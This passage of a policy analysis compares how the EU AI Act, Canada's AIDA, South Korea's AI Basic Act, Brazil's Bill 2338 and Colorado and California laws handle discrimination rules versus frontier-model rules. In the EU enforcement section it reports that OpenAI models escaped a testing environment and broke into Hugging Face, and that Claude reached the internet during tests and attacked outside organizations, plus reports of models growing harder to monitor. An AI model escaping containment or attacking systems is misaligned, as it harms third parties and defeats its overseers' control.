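The long delays all apply to the high-risk rules and the institutions around them. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not change when enforcement against model developers begins. The rules for hiring tools are now due to start 28 months after the model duties, up from 12.

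The delay will also last beyond December 2027 for some products. The Act exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the rules start, unless their makers later change the design significantly. According to the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, one lawful sale before the deadline protects every later copy of the same type and model. A vendor that launches a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private employers for years without checking it for bias under the Act. Many vendors retrain and redesign their software often, so the exemption may not last long in practice, but it also gives them a reason to leave old designs unchanged. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design stays the same.

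The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that gives rejected applicants a right to an explanation. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the article that defines that category doesn't apply until December 2027. The most natural reading is that applicants have to wait until then. European discrimination and data-protection law still apply in the meantime.

### What the rights provisions gained

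The new ban covers realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person engaged in sexual activity, unless the person has explicitly consented. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. A company breaks these rules if it sells a system intended to produce such material. It also breaks them if it lacks adequate safeguards against foreseeable misuse and users can reliably produce the material without significant technical changes to its system.

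A "nudifier" app fails the first test. A general image generator that undresses people on request could fail the second, even if its maker never advertised that function. The maker can keep the product on the market if it has good filters and fixes the ones that users get around. The Act does not bind people who use AI for purely private purposes, so making such an image at home is a matter for criminal law.

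The second test is unusual among the Act's bans because it requires the maker of a general system to anticipate what users will do with it. Rules on dangerous model capabilities take a similar approach. Here legislators used it to protect a fundamental right, without requiring evidence that only the most advanced models pose the risk. The model rules do require that evidence, which makes discrimination hard to fit into them.

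The Omnibus widens permission to process sensitive data, so a retailer in Lyon may now use such data to check a purchased hiring tool for bias, and a model developer may use it to check a model. Both must show that synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough, restrict access to the sensitive data, share it with no one else, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. If the retailer found that the tool rejected more applicants of one ethnic origin, it could send the vendor statistics but not the underlying records.

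The amended Act states that this permission does not oblige companies to look for bias, so its value depends on whether they want to. During the original negotiations, Parliament had fought to stop the Commission from creating a new legal basis for processing sensitive data. Caroli feared that extending such a basis to every AI provider would allow mass collection of data whose use EU law had mostly prohibited. Both objections could prove right if careful companies do little testing and careless ones cite bias as a reason to collect more data.

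Parliament and the Council also rejected the Commission's proposal to stop requiring makers to list products they consider exempt from the high-risk rules in a public EU database. Freshfields, a law firm, reports that the duty survived with less paperwork. The listings help enforcement because regulators would struggle to question exemptions they didn't know about.

Other changes reduced what the Act requires. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. The Act's rules no longer apply directly to most AI in machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

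### Missing standards and missing authorities

The regulation gives two main reasons for the delay. Technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies that would apply the rules.

The high-risk rules state goals in general terms. For example, the maker of a CV-ranking tool must look for bias in its data, but the Act doesn't specify which tests to run or how large a disparity is acceptable. European standards are supposed to supply these details, and a product that follows them is legally presumed to comply. In 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish the standards by April 2025. They were still working on them in September 2026, according to legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). Raposo doubts that one set of standards can suit fields as different as healthcare, policing and education.

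Member states were late too. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point for enforcing the Act, though the deadline was August 2025. The figure comes from a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai. Caroli considers this the more serious failure, because companies can show compliance without standards, which are voluntary, but nobody can enforce the law without an enforcement authority.

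The certification industry described a third shortage, of certifiers. In Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, a trade association for testing companies, explained that until governments set up their authorities, they could not approve the independent bodies that certify AI systems. Only some high-risk systems need outside certification. In the list that includes hiring, credit and policing, the amended regulation mentions it only for biometric systems. The maker of a CV-ranking tool assesses its own product, so a lack of certifiers did not prevent the rules for such tools from starting.

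The stated reasons for the delay are weak for some duties. The retailer can tell candidates about its tool and put a competent person in charge of overseeing it without a European technical standard. It would need to know whether the tool is high-risk, and the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on that question, but the Act already made clear that CV-ranking tools are high-risk. Legislators could have let the simplest duties begin on time and postponed the technical ones.

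They could also have copied the approach to general-purpose models. The Code of Practice came out late, only three weeks before the model duties began, but the Commission kept the date. Developers had a year to adjust before anyone could fine them. A similar year without fines would have given makers of hiring tools time to adapt while still requiring them to comply, although it might have made little difference in countries without a working authority.

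Politics helps explain why legislators chose a full postponement. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, wrote a report for the Commission that blamed heavy regulation for part of Europe's economic weakness. In September 2025 he said that the AI Act's first rules had caused no major complications and that the Code had helped clarify companies' duties. But he called for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood. Two months later, the Commission also proposed delaying the high-risk rules while keeping the model rules in effect.

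### Objections from consumer groups, industry and scholars

In November 2025, more than 120 civil-society organizations and trade unions, including the network European Digital Rights, warned that leaked drafts of the package amounted to the largest rollback of digital rights in EU history. Much of their concern was about data protection, which the package also covered.

Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer organization BEUC, told Euronews that the proposal could only be read as deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". That description is doubtful for the AI part of the proposal. The duties of the largest model developers all stayed on the original schedule, and the delay helped anyone who makes or uses a high-risk system, including small vendors, banks and police forces. Large technology companies also gained something, because they sell such systems too.

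Industry did not get the changes it wanted to the model rules. An industry group quoted by Euronews (2025) complained that the Omnibus had missed the chance "to raise the outdated compute threshold" for models with systemic risk. The group also wanted to change how the Act's copyright duties apply to training outside Europe. Legislators left the threshold at 10^25 operations. If they had raised it to 10^26, the level in Biden's executive order, the 400-billion-parameter model behind the CV-ranking tool would no longer have been presumed to pose systemic risks. The Commission can still raise the threshold without new legislation, so industry may yet get this change.

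Raposo also objects that only a few frontier developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses the threshold. This is a minor flaw in a rule meant for a few frontier developers, since a start-up can usually estimate that its model is far below the threshold. It could be a problem for a company that heavily retrains someone else's model without knowing how much computation was used to train the original.

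Raposo argues more broadly that the Act is badly designed and that new dates do not fix this. She praises the ban on sexual images as the kind of specific fix the rest of the Omnibus lacked. She also argues that complicated rules favor companies with enough money and lawyers to deal with them, and doubts that such rules protect fundamental rights well. The Good Lobby, a nonprofit that helps citizens influence policy, worries that people affected by AI at school, at work or in dealings with the police may be the least able to use a complicated oversight system to challenge the AI.

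### Would a separate law have started on time?

The AI Act's rules for frontier models kept their dates, while many of its civil-rights protections were delayed. The delayed rules were the ones that needed standards, certifiers or national authorities, which suggests that the delays came from those requirements rather than from a decision to sacrifice rights for frontier rules. The Omnibus also postponed rules for AI in medical devices and other products, which mainly protect people's physical safety. The Act's bans, which include some of its strongest rights protections, kept their date and grew in number.

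Use-based rules depend more on standards and national authorities than model rules do. The Code's chairs expected 5 to 15 companies to follow its safety chapter, and a single office in Brussels supervises them. Annex III covers eight areas of life and applies to an unknown but much larger number of vendors and users, supervised by authorities in 27 countries. A separate European law on hiring, credit and policing would have needed the same standards from the same two bodies, and enforcement by the same slow governments.

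Combining the subjects in one law could still have contributed to the delay in two ways. First, the Act scheduled the model duties earlier, so when the political mood turned against regulation in 2025, those duties were in force or about to be, while the high-risk rules were a year away. It is easier to delay a rule that companies have not yet had to follow than to suspend one they already follow. Second, according to the theory of vote trading, people who get their half of a bargain first have less reason to defend the other half. But there is no public evidence that supporters of the model rules gave up the high-risk rules to protect their own, and two separate laws could have had the same staggered dates.

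The other possibility is that the high-risk rules and the model rules competed for staff. The best evidence for this is the Commission's late guidance on high-risk systems, since the AI Office was working on both sets of rules. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in the months before its enforcement powers began. That left 100 for other work, though this included promoting AI in industry and public services. The AI Office also could not have caused national governments or standards bodies to miss their deadlines.

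Combining civil-rights protections and frontier rules in one law also put the frontier rules at risk. Once the Commission reopened the Act to help makers of high-risk systems, industry could ask for a higher compute threshold in the same bill. Legislators refused, so the frontier rules did not change, but a separate law on models would not have been open to amendment.

### Enforcement against model developers since August 2026

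On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained powers to demand documents from model developers, evaluate their models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI. A regulation that entered into force on 10 August governs how the Commission gets access to a model and how a developer can defend itself before a fine. Future of Life Institute reproduces the text in *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

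The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It faced an urgent case immediately, because in July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Anthropic also reported that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organizations. Benifei, one of the Act's negotiators, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a corporate blog post.

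The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce such risks. Mätzler's firm represents model developers in the EU and saw the process from their side.

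In September a Commission spokesperson said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, and added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and asked for more (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By late November the Commission was asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

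By 6 December the Commission had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic but had not opened formal investigations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies.

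The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. Lawyers have argued that the exemption covers both companies' incidents, since they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes could still show a failure to assess risks properly. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose, so an accidental break-in probably would not count. If the lawyers are right, the frontier provisions have a serious gap, because some of the worst risks arise before release.

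In November 2026, The Future Society, two other nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked EU leaders in a letter to enforce the model rules in full. They said the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Future Society had defended including rights risks in the Code a year and a half earlier. The delay of the high-risk rules was already law by the time of the letter, but the requests in Uuk's summary of it concern only advanced models.

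### No public case on discrimination

None of the enforcement steps reported under the model rules by early December 2026 concerned discrimination or another fundamental right. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. The Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October, and the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* lists the meeting's subjects as loss of control, difficulty monitoring models, and AI that improves itself. The Office may have asked developers privately how they handled discrimination.

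The AI Office's choice of cases is understandable after two of the leading developers' models broke into other companies' computers. A single dramatic event seldom reveals bias in a model, so the lack of a discrimination case doesn't prove that the Office considers discrimination less important than security. But the model rules have not yet produced results for people who wanted them to protect civil rights.

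The Commission's best-known rights case involving generative AI relies on the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, rather than the AI Act. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X under that law over Grok's sexual images (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). At the time, the AI Act did not specifically ban such images, and the AI Office could not yet enforce its rules for models.

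A similar case could now go to the AI Office. The ban on these images took effect on 2 December 2026, and the Omnibus made the Office the only enforcer of the Act for AI systems built into the largest platforms. It also put the Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on one of its models, the Office would check from December 2027 whether the tool complied with the high-risk rules. National authorities would still check a tool from an independent vendor that licensed the same model. So for some products, one regulator will oversee both the model and its effects on people's rights, and could trace a biased ranking back to the model that produced it.

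The new tasks also raise the risk that the two subjects will compete for the same officials. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the EU's budget negotiations. In a mildly encouraging early sign, the Office published a draft template for fundamental rights impact assessments in November 2026, while it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights helped prepare the draft, and hospitals and other public bodies can comment on it until 15 January 2027. Under the original timetable, they would have had to start writing the assessments in August 2026, three months before the draft came out.

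## Combined laws in Canada, South Korea and Brazil, 2022–2026

Canada, South Korea and Brazil borrowed the EU's idea of setting duties according to risk, and each put rules on discrimination and on general-purpose or very large models into one bill. Only South Korea has enacted its version. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, and Brazil's has been in the lower house of Congress since March 2025.

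### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) on 16 June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, a larger reform of private-sector privacy law, according to Blakes' *Federal Government Proposes New Law*. AIDA would have required anyone responsible for a "high-impact system" to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of "harm or biased output" (quoted in Thomasen 2023). According to the legal database DataGuidance, the act defined harm as physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to property, or economic loss, and biased output as output that treated someone worse, directly or indirectly and without justification, on a prohibited ground of discrimination. The word "indirectly" would have covered disparate impact as well as deliberate discrimination.

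The bill left the term "high-impact" undefined. McCarthy Tétrault's *The Dawn of AI Law* notes that the government planned to define it later by regulation, so members of Parliament had to consider duties without knowing which systems they would apply to. In November 2023, seventeen months after introducing the bill, Innovation Minister François-Philippe Champagne sent a House of Commons committee a substantial rewrite. The text, published by his department as ISED (2023), lists seven classes of high-impact use: employment, access to services, biometrics, the moderation and ranking of online content, health care and emergency services, courts and tribunals, and policing. AIDA would not have regulated government bodies, but it would have covered a company that sold software to the police.

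The rewrite also added duties for general-purpose systems, defined as those designed for use in many fields, including fields their developers had not thought of. Before first releasing one, a developer would have had to assess the harm and biased output that any reasonably foreseeable use could cause, reduce those risks, and test whether the measures worked. A qualified outsider would then have checked the developer's compliance. If the system generated text, images, audio or video, the developer would also have had to make its best efforts to let the public recognize the output as AI-generated.

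These duties went further on bias than the EU's final text. The developer of the model behind a CV-ranking tool could not have avoided addressing discrimination by arguing that weaker models discriminate too. The rewrite did little to address extreme risks. It had no compute threshold and no list of dangerous capabilities to test for, and the department's main example of a society-wide risk was disinformation spread through undetectable synthetic media. Later regulations could have created a frontier tier by treating some types of general-purpose system more strictly, but the text did not guarantee this. The duties also began only when a system reached the market, so they would not have covered accidents during a developer's own testing.

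### Did bundling or the calendar kill the Canadian bill?

Canadians argued much more about combining AI and privacy in one bill than about combining rules on bias with rules on general-purpose systems. The New Democratic Party asked the Speaker of the House to divide the bill for voting, and in November 2022 the Speaker ordered a separate vote on AIDA at second reading, when members approve a bill in principle. Both parts passed, and the whole bill went to committee in April 2023, as Fasken's *Bill C-27* (2023) records. In 2024 a coalition of rights groups, including Amnesty International Canada, asked the minister to withdraw AIDA from the bill even though they wanted rules against algorithmic discrimination, partly because the government had consulted the public so little.

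The committee dealt with privacy first. According to the minister's covering letter, the committee asked in October 2023 for the full text of the privacy amendments but was willing to wait for the AI amendments until its hearings turned to AIDA. Members began voting on individual clauses in the spring of 2024 and never reached AIDA, which was in clause 39. That autumn, a dispute over government documents about a green-technology fund took up nearly all of the House's time. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the Governor General prorogued Parliament at his request, ending the session and the government's unfinished bills. KYE Protocol's compliance tracker, *AIDA*, lists the act as lapsed.

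The bill ran out of time, and combining AI with privacy had used up much of the time it needed. A separate AI bill would not have had to wait behind the privacy clauses, but it might still have failed, because the government took so long to say what AIDA covered and many of the bill's critics objected to AIDA itself. Splitting the bill late would not have saved it either. In December 2024 the government announced that it would split another contested bill, on online harms, and that bill died when Parliament was prorogued a month later.

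None of this is evidence that either the general-purpose duties or the rules on biased output reduced support for the other. Some work on both subjects continued without the bill. The government had opened a Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 to study the risks of advanced models, and people could still bring discrimination complaints under existing human-rights law.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

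South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of the act promotes the AI industry. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the law's duties for companies into three tracks: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety requirements for frontier models, and broader duties for high-impact AI.

In the Korean act, high-impact AI means a system used in a listed field, such as hiring, lending, health care or energy, that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) sets out what a company must do:

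- give a meaningful explanation of the system's results and main criteria, with a summary of its training data;
- write and carry out a plan to protect users;
- make sure a human can supervise the system and intervene;
- document the steps it took to make the system safe and trustworthy.

The company only has to "make efforts" to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, and the act, unlike the EU's, has no list of banned uses.

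The safety duties in Article 32 apply to "high-performance" AI, which Cooley describes as systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and be ready to detect and respond to safety incidents. The Korean threshold matches the one in Biden's executive order, so the model behind the hiring tool in Lyon would fall below it. A larger model that a bank used to screen loans could come under both sets of duties, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out.

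Much of the detail of South Korea's law is in a presidential decree, ministry notices and non-binding guidelines. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* explains that the notices specify what companies must document, when they must file it and how they should manage risks. The government can therefore tighten or relax much of either the civil-rights protections or the rules for the most capable models without a new law.

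South Korea's penalties are weak for both the civil-rights protections and the rules for the most capable models. Officials prefer to order a company to correct a breach before they fine it, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, according to Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation*. Unlike the EU's maximum, it does not rise with a company's turnover. The fine would be negligible for a leading developer, although an order to suspend a service could cost much more.

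### What Korea has enforced

Before the act took effect, the Ministry of Science and ICT rejected calls to suspend the duties but agreed to suspend fines, as Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. The grace period lasts at least a year. During it, the ministry generally defers investigations as well as fines, except for serious social harm such as deaths or human-rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents saying that suspending fines should have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". It also argues that the decree narrowed the act's reach.

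In practice, the ministry has spent the first year giving advice, through a help desk and published guidelines on both high-impact AI and advanced AI safety. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, October 2026) described an approach that focuses on guidance and settling the system in, and leaves punishment for later. No fine under either half of the law had become public by mid-November.

Companies still disagree about whom the act covers. At a forum on 16 November, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the Seoul firm Bae, Kim & Lee, gave the example of a bank that screens loan applications with software it built itself. The bank could argue that it is not an AI business under the act because it provides its customers with loans, not AI. Applicants might then never learn that software had assessed their applications, and would have little reason to challenge the result. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김,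 2026) reports that Kang did not endorse this reading but wanted the law to rule it out. The EU's AI Act avoids the problem because its duties for deployers depend on using a system, regardless of who built it.

Kang also found it unclear whether high-impact AI includes insurance pricing, automated investment, or personnel decisions after hiring. Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service said at the same forum that the act does too little to compensate victims or to divide responsibility between developers and operators.

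Legislators have proposed strengthening both halves of the act. They introduced nine bills to amend it between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One, led by Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party, would let the government designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another, led by Jeon Jong-deok of the left-wing Progressive Party, would add AI that strongly influences job placement, task allocation and personnel management to the high-impact category.

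The sponsors come from opposite ends of the Assembly's political spectrum, and neither bill would weaken the other half of the act. This is modest evidence that once a combined law is in force, each camp can build on it. All nine bills were at an early stage in August, and some of the others would relax duties such as labeling AI-generated content.

### Brazil's Bill 2338/2023

The Brazilian bill puts individual rights first. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in 2023. The original text, Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), defines discrimination by its purpose or effect and separately covers indirect discrimination.

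Under the version the Senate passed, people affected by AI have rights to information, privacy and nondiscrimination. If the system is high-risk, they can also demand an explanation, contest the decision and ask for human review. A rejected job applicant could therefore ask for a person to review the application. The EU's AI Act gives the applicant a right to an explanation but leaves human review to data-protection law.

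Brazil's AI bill would have regulators classify systems by their effects on human life and fundamental rights, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). The columnist Vilela explains that the bill would ban the most dangerous uses, including weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention and some forms of crime prediction. High-risk systems, in fields such as health and security, would have to meet strict requirements on transparency, safety and human oversight.

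Developers of general-purpose systems would have to judge before release whether their systems could pose a systemic risk. If so, they would have to document their tests, manage foreseeable risks and record those they could not remove. The Senate's text has no compute threshold and defines systemic risk by significant effects on individual and social fundamental rights. Large-scale discrimination would therefore easily qualify, without proof that only the most advanced models cause it. The bill does not single out loss of control or help with biological weapons, which would count only as threats to rights such as the right to life.

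### What the Senate changed

The Senate's AI committee tried to vote on the bill in June and July 2024 but put it off each time. Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news site, blamed lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry, along with resistance from the right. The government and the opposition then reached a deal, and the committee approved the bill on 5 December. The rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, removed Article 31, on developers' duties, and dropped the integrity of information as a criterion for identifying high-risk systems. Brasil de Fato reports that the dispute was about disinformation. Senators also took social-media algorithms off the high-risk list.

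The full Senate approved the bill on 10 December without recording individual votes, although three senators declared their opposition, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara*. To save the rest of the bill, supporters had agreed to remove provisions that the political right regarded as a route to censorship. The cuts affected both the civil-rights protections and the rules on advanced models, so the deal did not trade one for the other.

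### Stalled in the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, as Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* records. A special committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September, according to the research group Data Privacy Brasil (2025). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week and said he first had to talk to the Senate, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). The Senate must approve any changes the deputies make. The committee's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had still not finished his report at that point. In July congressional leaders put off the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

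The bill had still not advanced on 23 November. Leitão (2026), in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, blames deputies aligned with large technology companies. According to Leitão, the companies want to delay the vote as long as possible and then strip the bill of its substance, leaving risk classification and copyright to later regulation. Leitão is a columnist who plainly dislikes these deputies, but the copyright dispute is real. The bill would make AI developers pay rights holders (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*).

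The Senate's text would create a national system of AI regulators led by the data-protection authority, but under Brazil's constitution only the president can introduce most bills on how the executive is organized. The government therefore sent Congress a companion bill to create the system. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) expected the Chamber to consider the two bills together.

In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a narrower bill on consumers' rights, with rules on transparency, human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits for algorithmic discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). One committee's approval is weak evidence that civil-rights protections advance more easily in a separate bill, since the combined bill has already passed one house of Congress. The Chamber also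 tends to process related bills together, which can make it hard to keep subjects separate. By 1 October it had attached 37 other proposals to Bill 2338, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

The bill is less likely than Canada's was to lapse because a legislative session ends. Under the Chamber's rules, bills that come from the Senate survive an election, so this one should still be pending when the new Congress meets in February 2027.

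### The three texts compared

| | Canada | South Korea | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Part of a government privacy bill | Statute, with a decree, notices and guidelines | Senate bill, with a companion bill on the regulator |
| Rights provisions | Reduce harm and biased output in seven classes of use | Explanation, user protection and human oversight in listed fields; only "efforts" to assess effects on rights | Rights to explanation, challenge and human review; banned uses; duties for high-risk systems |
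| Frontier provisions | Risk assessment, testing and an outside check for all general-purpose systems | Risk management and incident response at 10^26 operations or more | Testing and documentation for general-purpose systems with systemic risk |
| Cut or weakened | Nothing in AIDA, since the committee never reached it | Decree narrowed the act's reach, and the ministry suspended most fines | Information-integrity criterion, Article 31, social-media algorithms |
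| Status at the end of 2026 | Dead since January 2025 | In force since January 2026, with most fines suspended | Passed by the Senate, stalled in the Chamber |

South Korea's law, the only one of the three to be enacted, requires the least of companies. That may be why it passed, but it also limits what can be learned from it about combined laws, because neither its civil-rights protections nor its rules for the most capable models have yet burdened anyone enough to provoke a serious attempt at repeal. The ministry is unlikely to impose fines before January 2027 except in cases of serious social harm. In Canada and Brazil, privacy, copyright and online speech slowed the bills most, and these subjects lie largely outside the rules on discrimination and on the most capable models.

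## American laws and bills that separate the two subjects, 2024–2026

Colorado and California each passed a law that covers only one of the two subjects. Colorado repealed its law on algorithmic discrimination in May 2026, before any company had to follow it. California's law on the most capable models is in force, but it passed only after the governor vetoed a stronger bill.

### Colorado's AI Act of 2024

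Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act on 17 May 2024. It covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, an important decision about someone's job, education, loan, housing, health care, insurance, or legal or government services. Companies that developed or used such systems had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination.

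The Act also set out how companies could meet that duty. A company using a system had to run a risk-management program, assess the system's impact every year, and tell the state's attorney general about any algorithmic discrimination it found. The developer had to document the known risks and give companies using the system the information they needed for their assessments. If the attorney general sued, a company that had followed its requirements would start with a presumption that it had met the duty.

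Suppose a retailer in Denver used a CV-ranking tool that passed 50% of men and 35% of women. The retailer would have had to consider in its yearly assessment whether the tool discriminated, so it should have found the gap without waiting for a rejected applicant to sue.

Governor Polis signed the Act but objected in a letter to legislators that discrimination laws usually target intentional conduct, while this one regulated results regardless of intent. He overlooked disparate-impact doctrine, which already covers some unintentional discrimination, although the Act went further by requiring companies to look for unintended effects in advance.

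### The repeal of May 2026

Legislators failed to agree on amendments in their regular session of 2025. In a special session that August, they only moved the law's start from February to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the Act with a narrower law. The privacy-law blog Byte Back (2026) and EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) describe the changes:

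| | Act of 2024 | Replacement, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that is a substantial factor in an important decision | Technology that processes personal data and materially influences such a decision |
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and users | Removed |
| Risk programs and impact assessments | Users | Removed |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and users | Removed |
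| Notice that a company is using the technology | Required | Required, in simpler form |
| After an adverse decision | Explanation, correction of data, human review | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review in some cases |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the breach |

The replacement drops the concept of algorithmic discrimination, but companies are still liable if a decision materially influenced by the technology breaks existing anti-discrimination law. It divides fault between developer and user according to each one's responsibility, and it forbids contracts that shift liability for discrimination from one to the other. This could help job applicants who want to hold a software vendor responsible. The replacement also covers people outside Colorado whom a Colorado business evaluates.

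The Denver retailer would now have to tell applicants about the tool and explain the tool's role to those who were rejected. A rejected woman could ask a trained person to reconsider her application. But neither the retailer nor the vendor would have to compare the pass rates for men and women, and an applicant who knows only about her own rejection cannot tell whether women pass less often than men. EPIC adds that the law exempts many of the industries most likely to use such technology.

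### What brought the repeal about

Business groups had attacked the 2024 Act from the start for its breadth, cost and uncertain requirements. They could also point to Europe, which was delaying its own high-risk rules. Even Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both the Act and its replacement, came to call the original "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

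On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It instructed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered onerous. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration needed courts, Congress or the states themselves to act. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the White House also directly pressured Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah.

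The order named only one state law, Colorado's. According to the order, a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal results. A leaked draft had also criticized California's law on the most capable models, but the signed version did not mention it. Keeping civil-rights protections separate from rules for the most capable models therefore did not protect Colorado's Act from the federal government.

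In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado, and the Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. EPIC reports that xAI accused the state of violating the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The equal-protection claim had some basis, because the Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination exempted the use of AI to make an applicant pool more diverse. A challenger could argue that the state was allowing some distinctions by race while punishing others. The legislature repealed many of the disputed provisions before any court ruled on these arguments, so there may be little left for a court to decide.

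xAI's lawsuit may have influenced what legislators removed from the Act, but they would probably have weakened it without the suit, though perhaps by less. Polis had doubts about the Act in 2024, and legislators had been trying to amend it since 2025, before xAI sued. The governor also supported a Republican plan in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which Colorado's attorney general opposed.

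Other single-subject rights measures have had mixed results. In March 2025, Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's Act. But Illinois amended its Human Rights Act in 2024 to forbid employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and the amendment took effect on schedule in January 2026. California's Civil Rights Council updated its employment rules to cover automated decisions starting in October 2025. The Illinois and California measures extended existing discrimination law instead of creating a separate compliance system for AI, which gave businesses less to oppose.

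### California's veto and its second attempt

California's first bill on the most capable models, SB 1047, applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, outside auditors would have checked their compliance every year.

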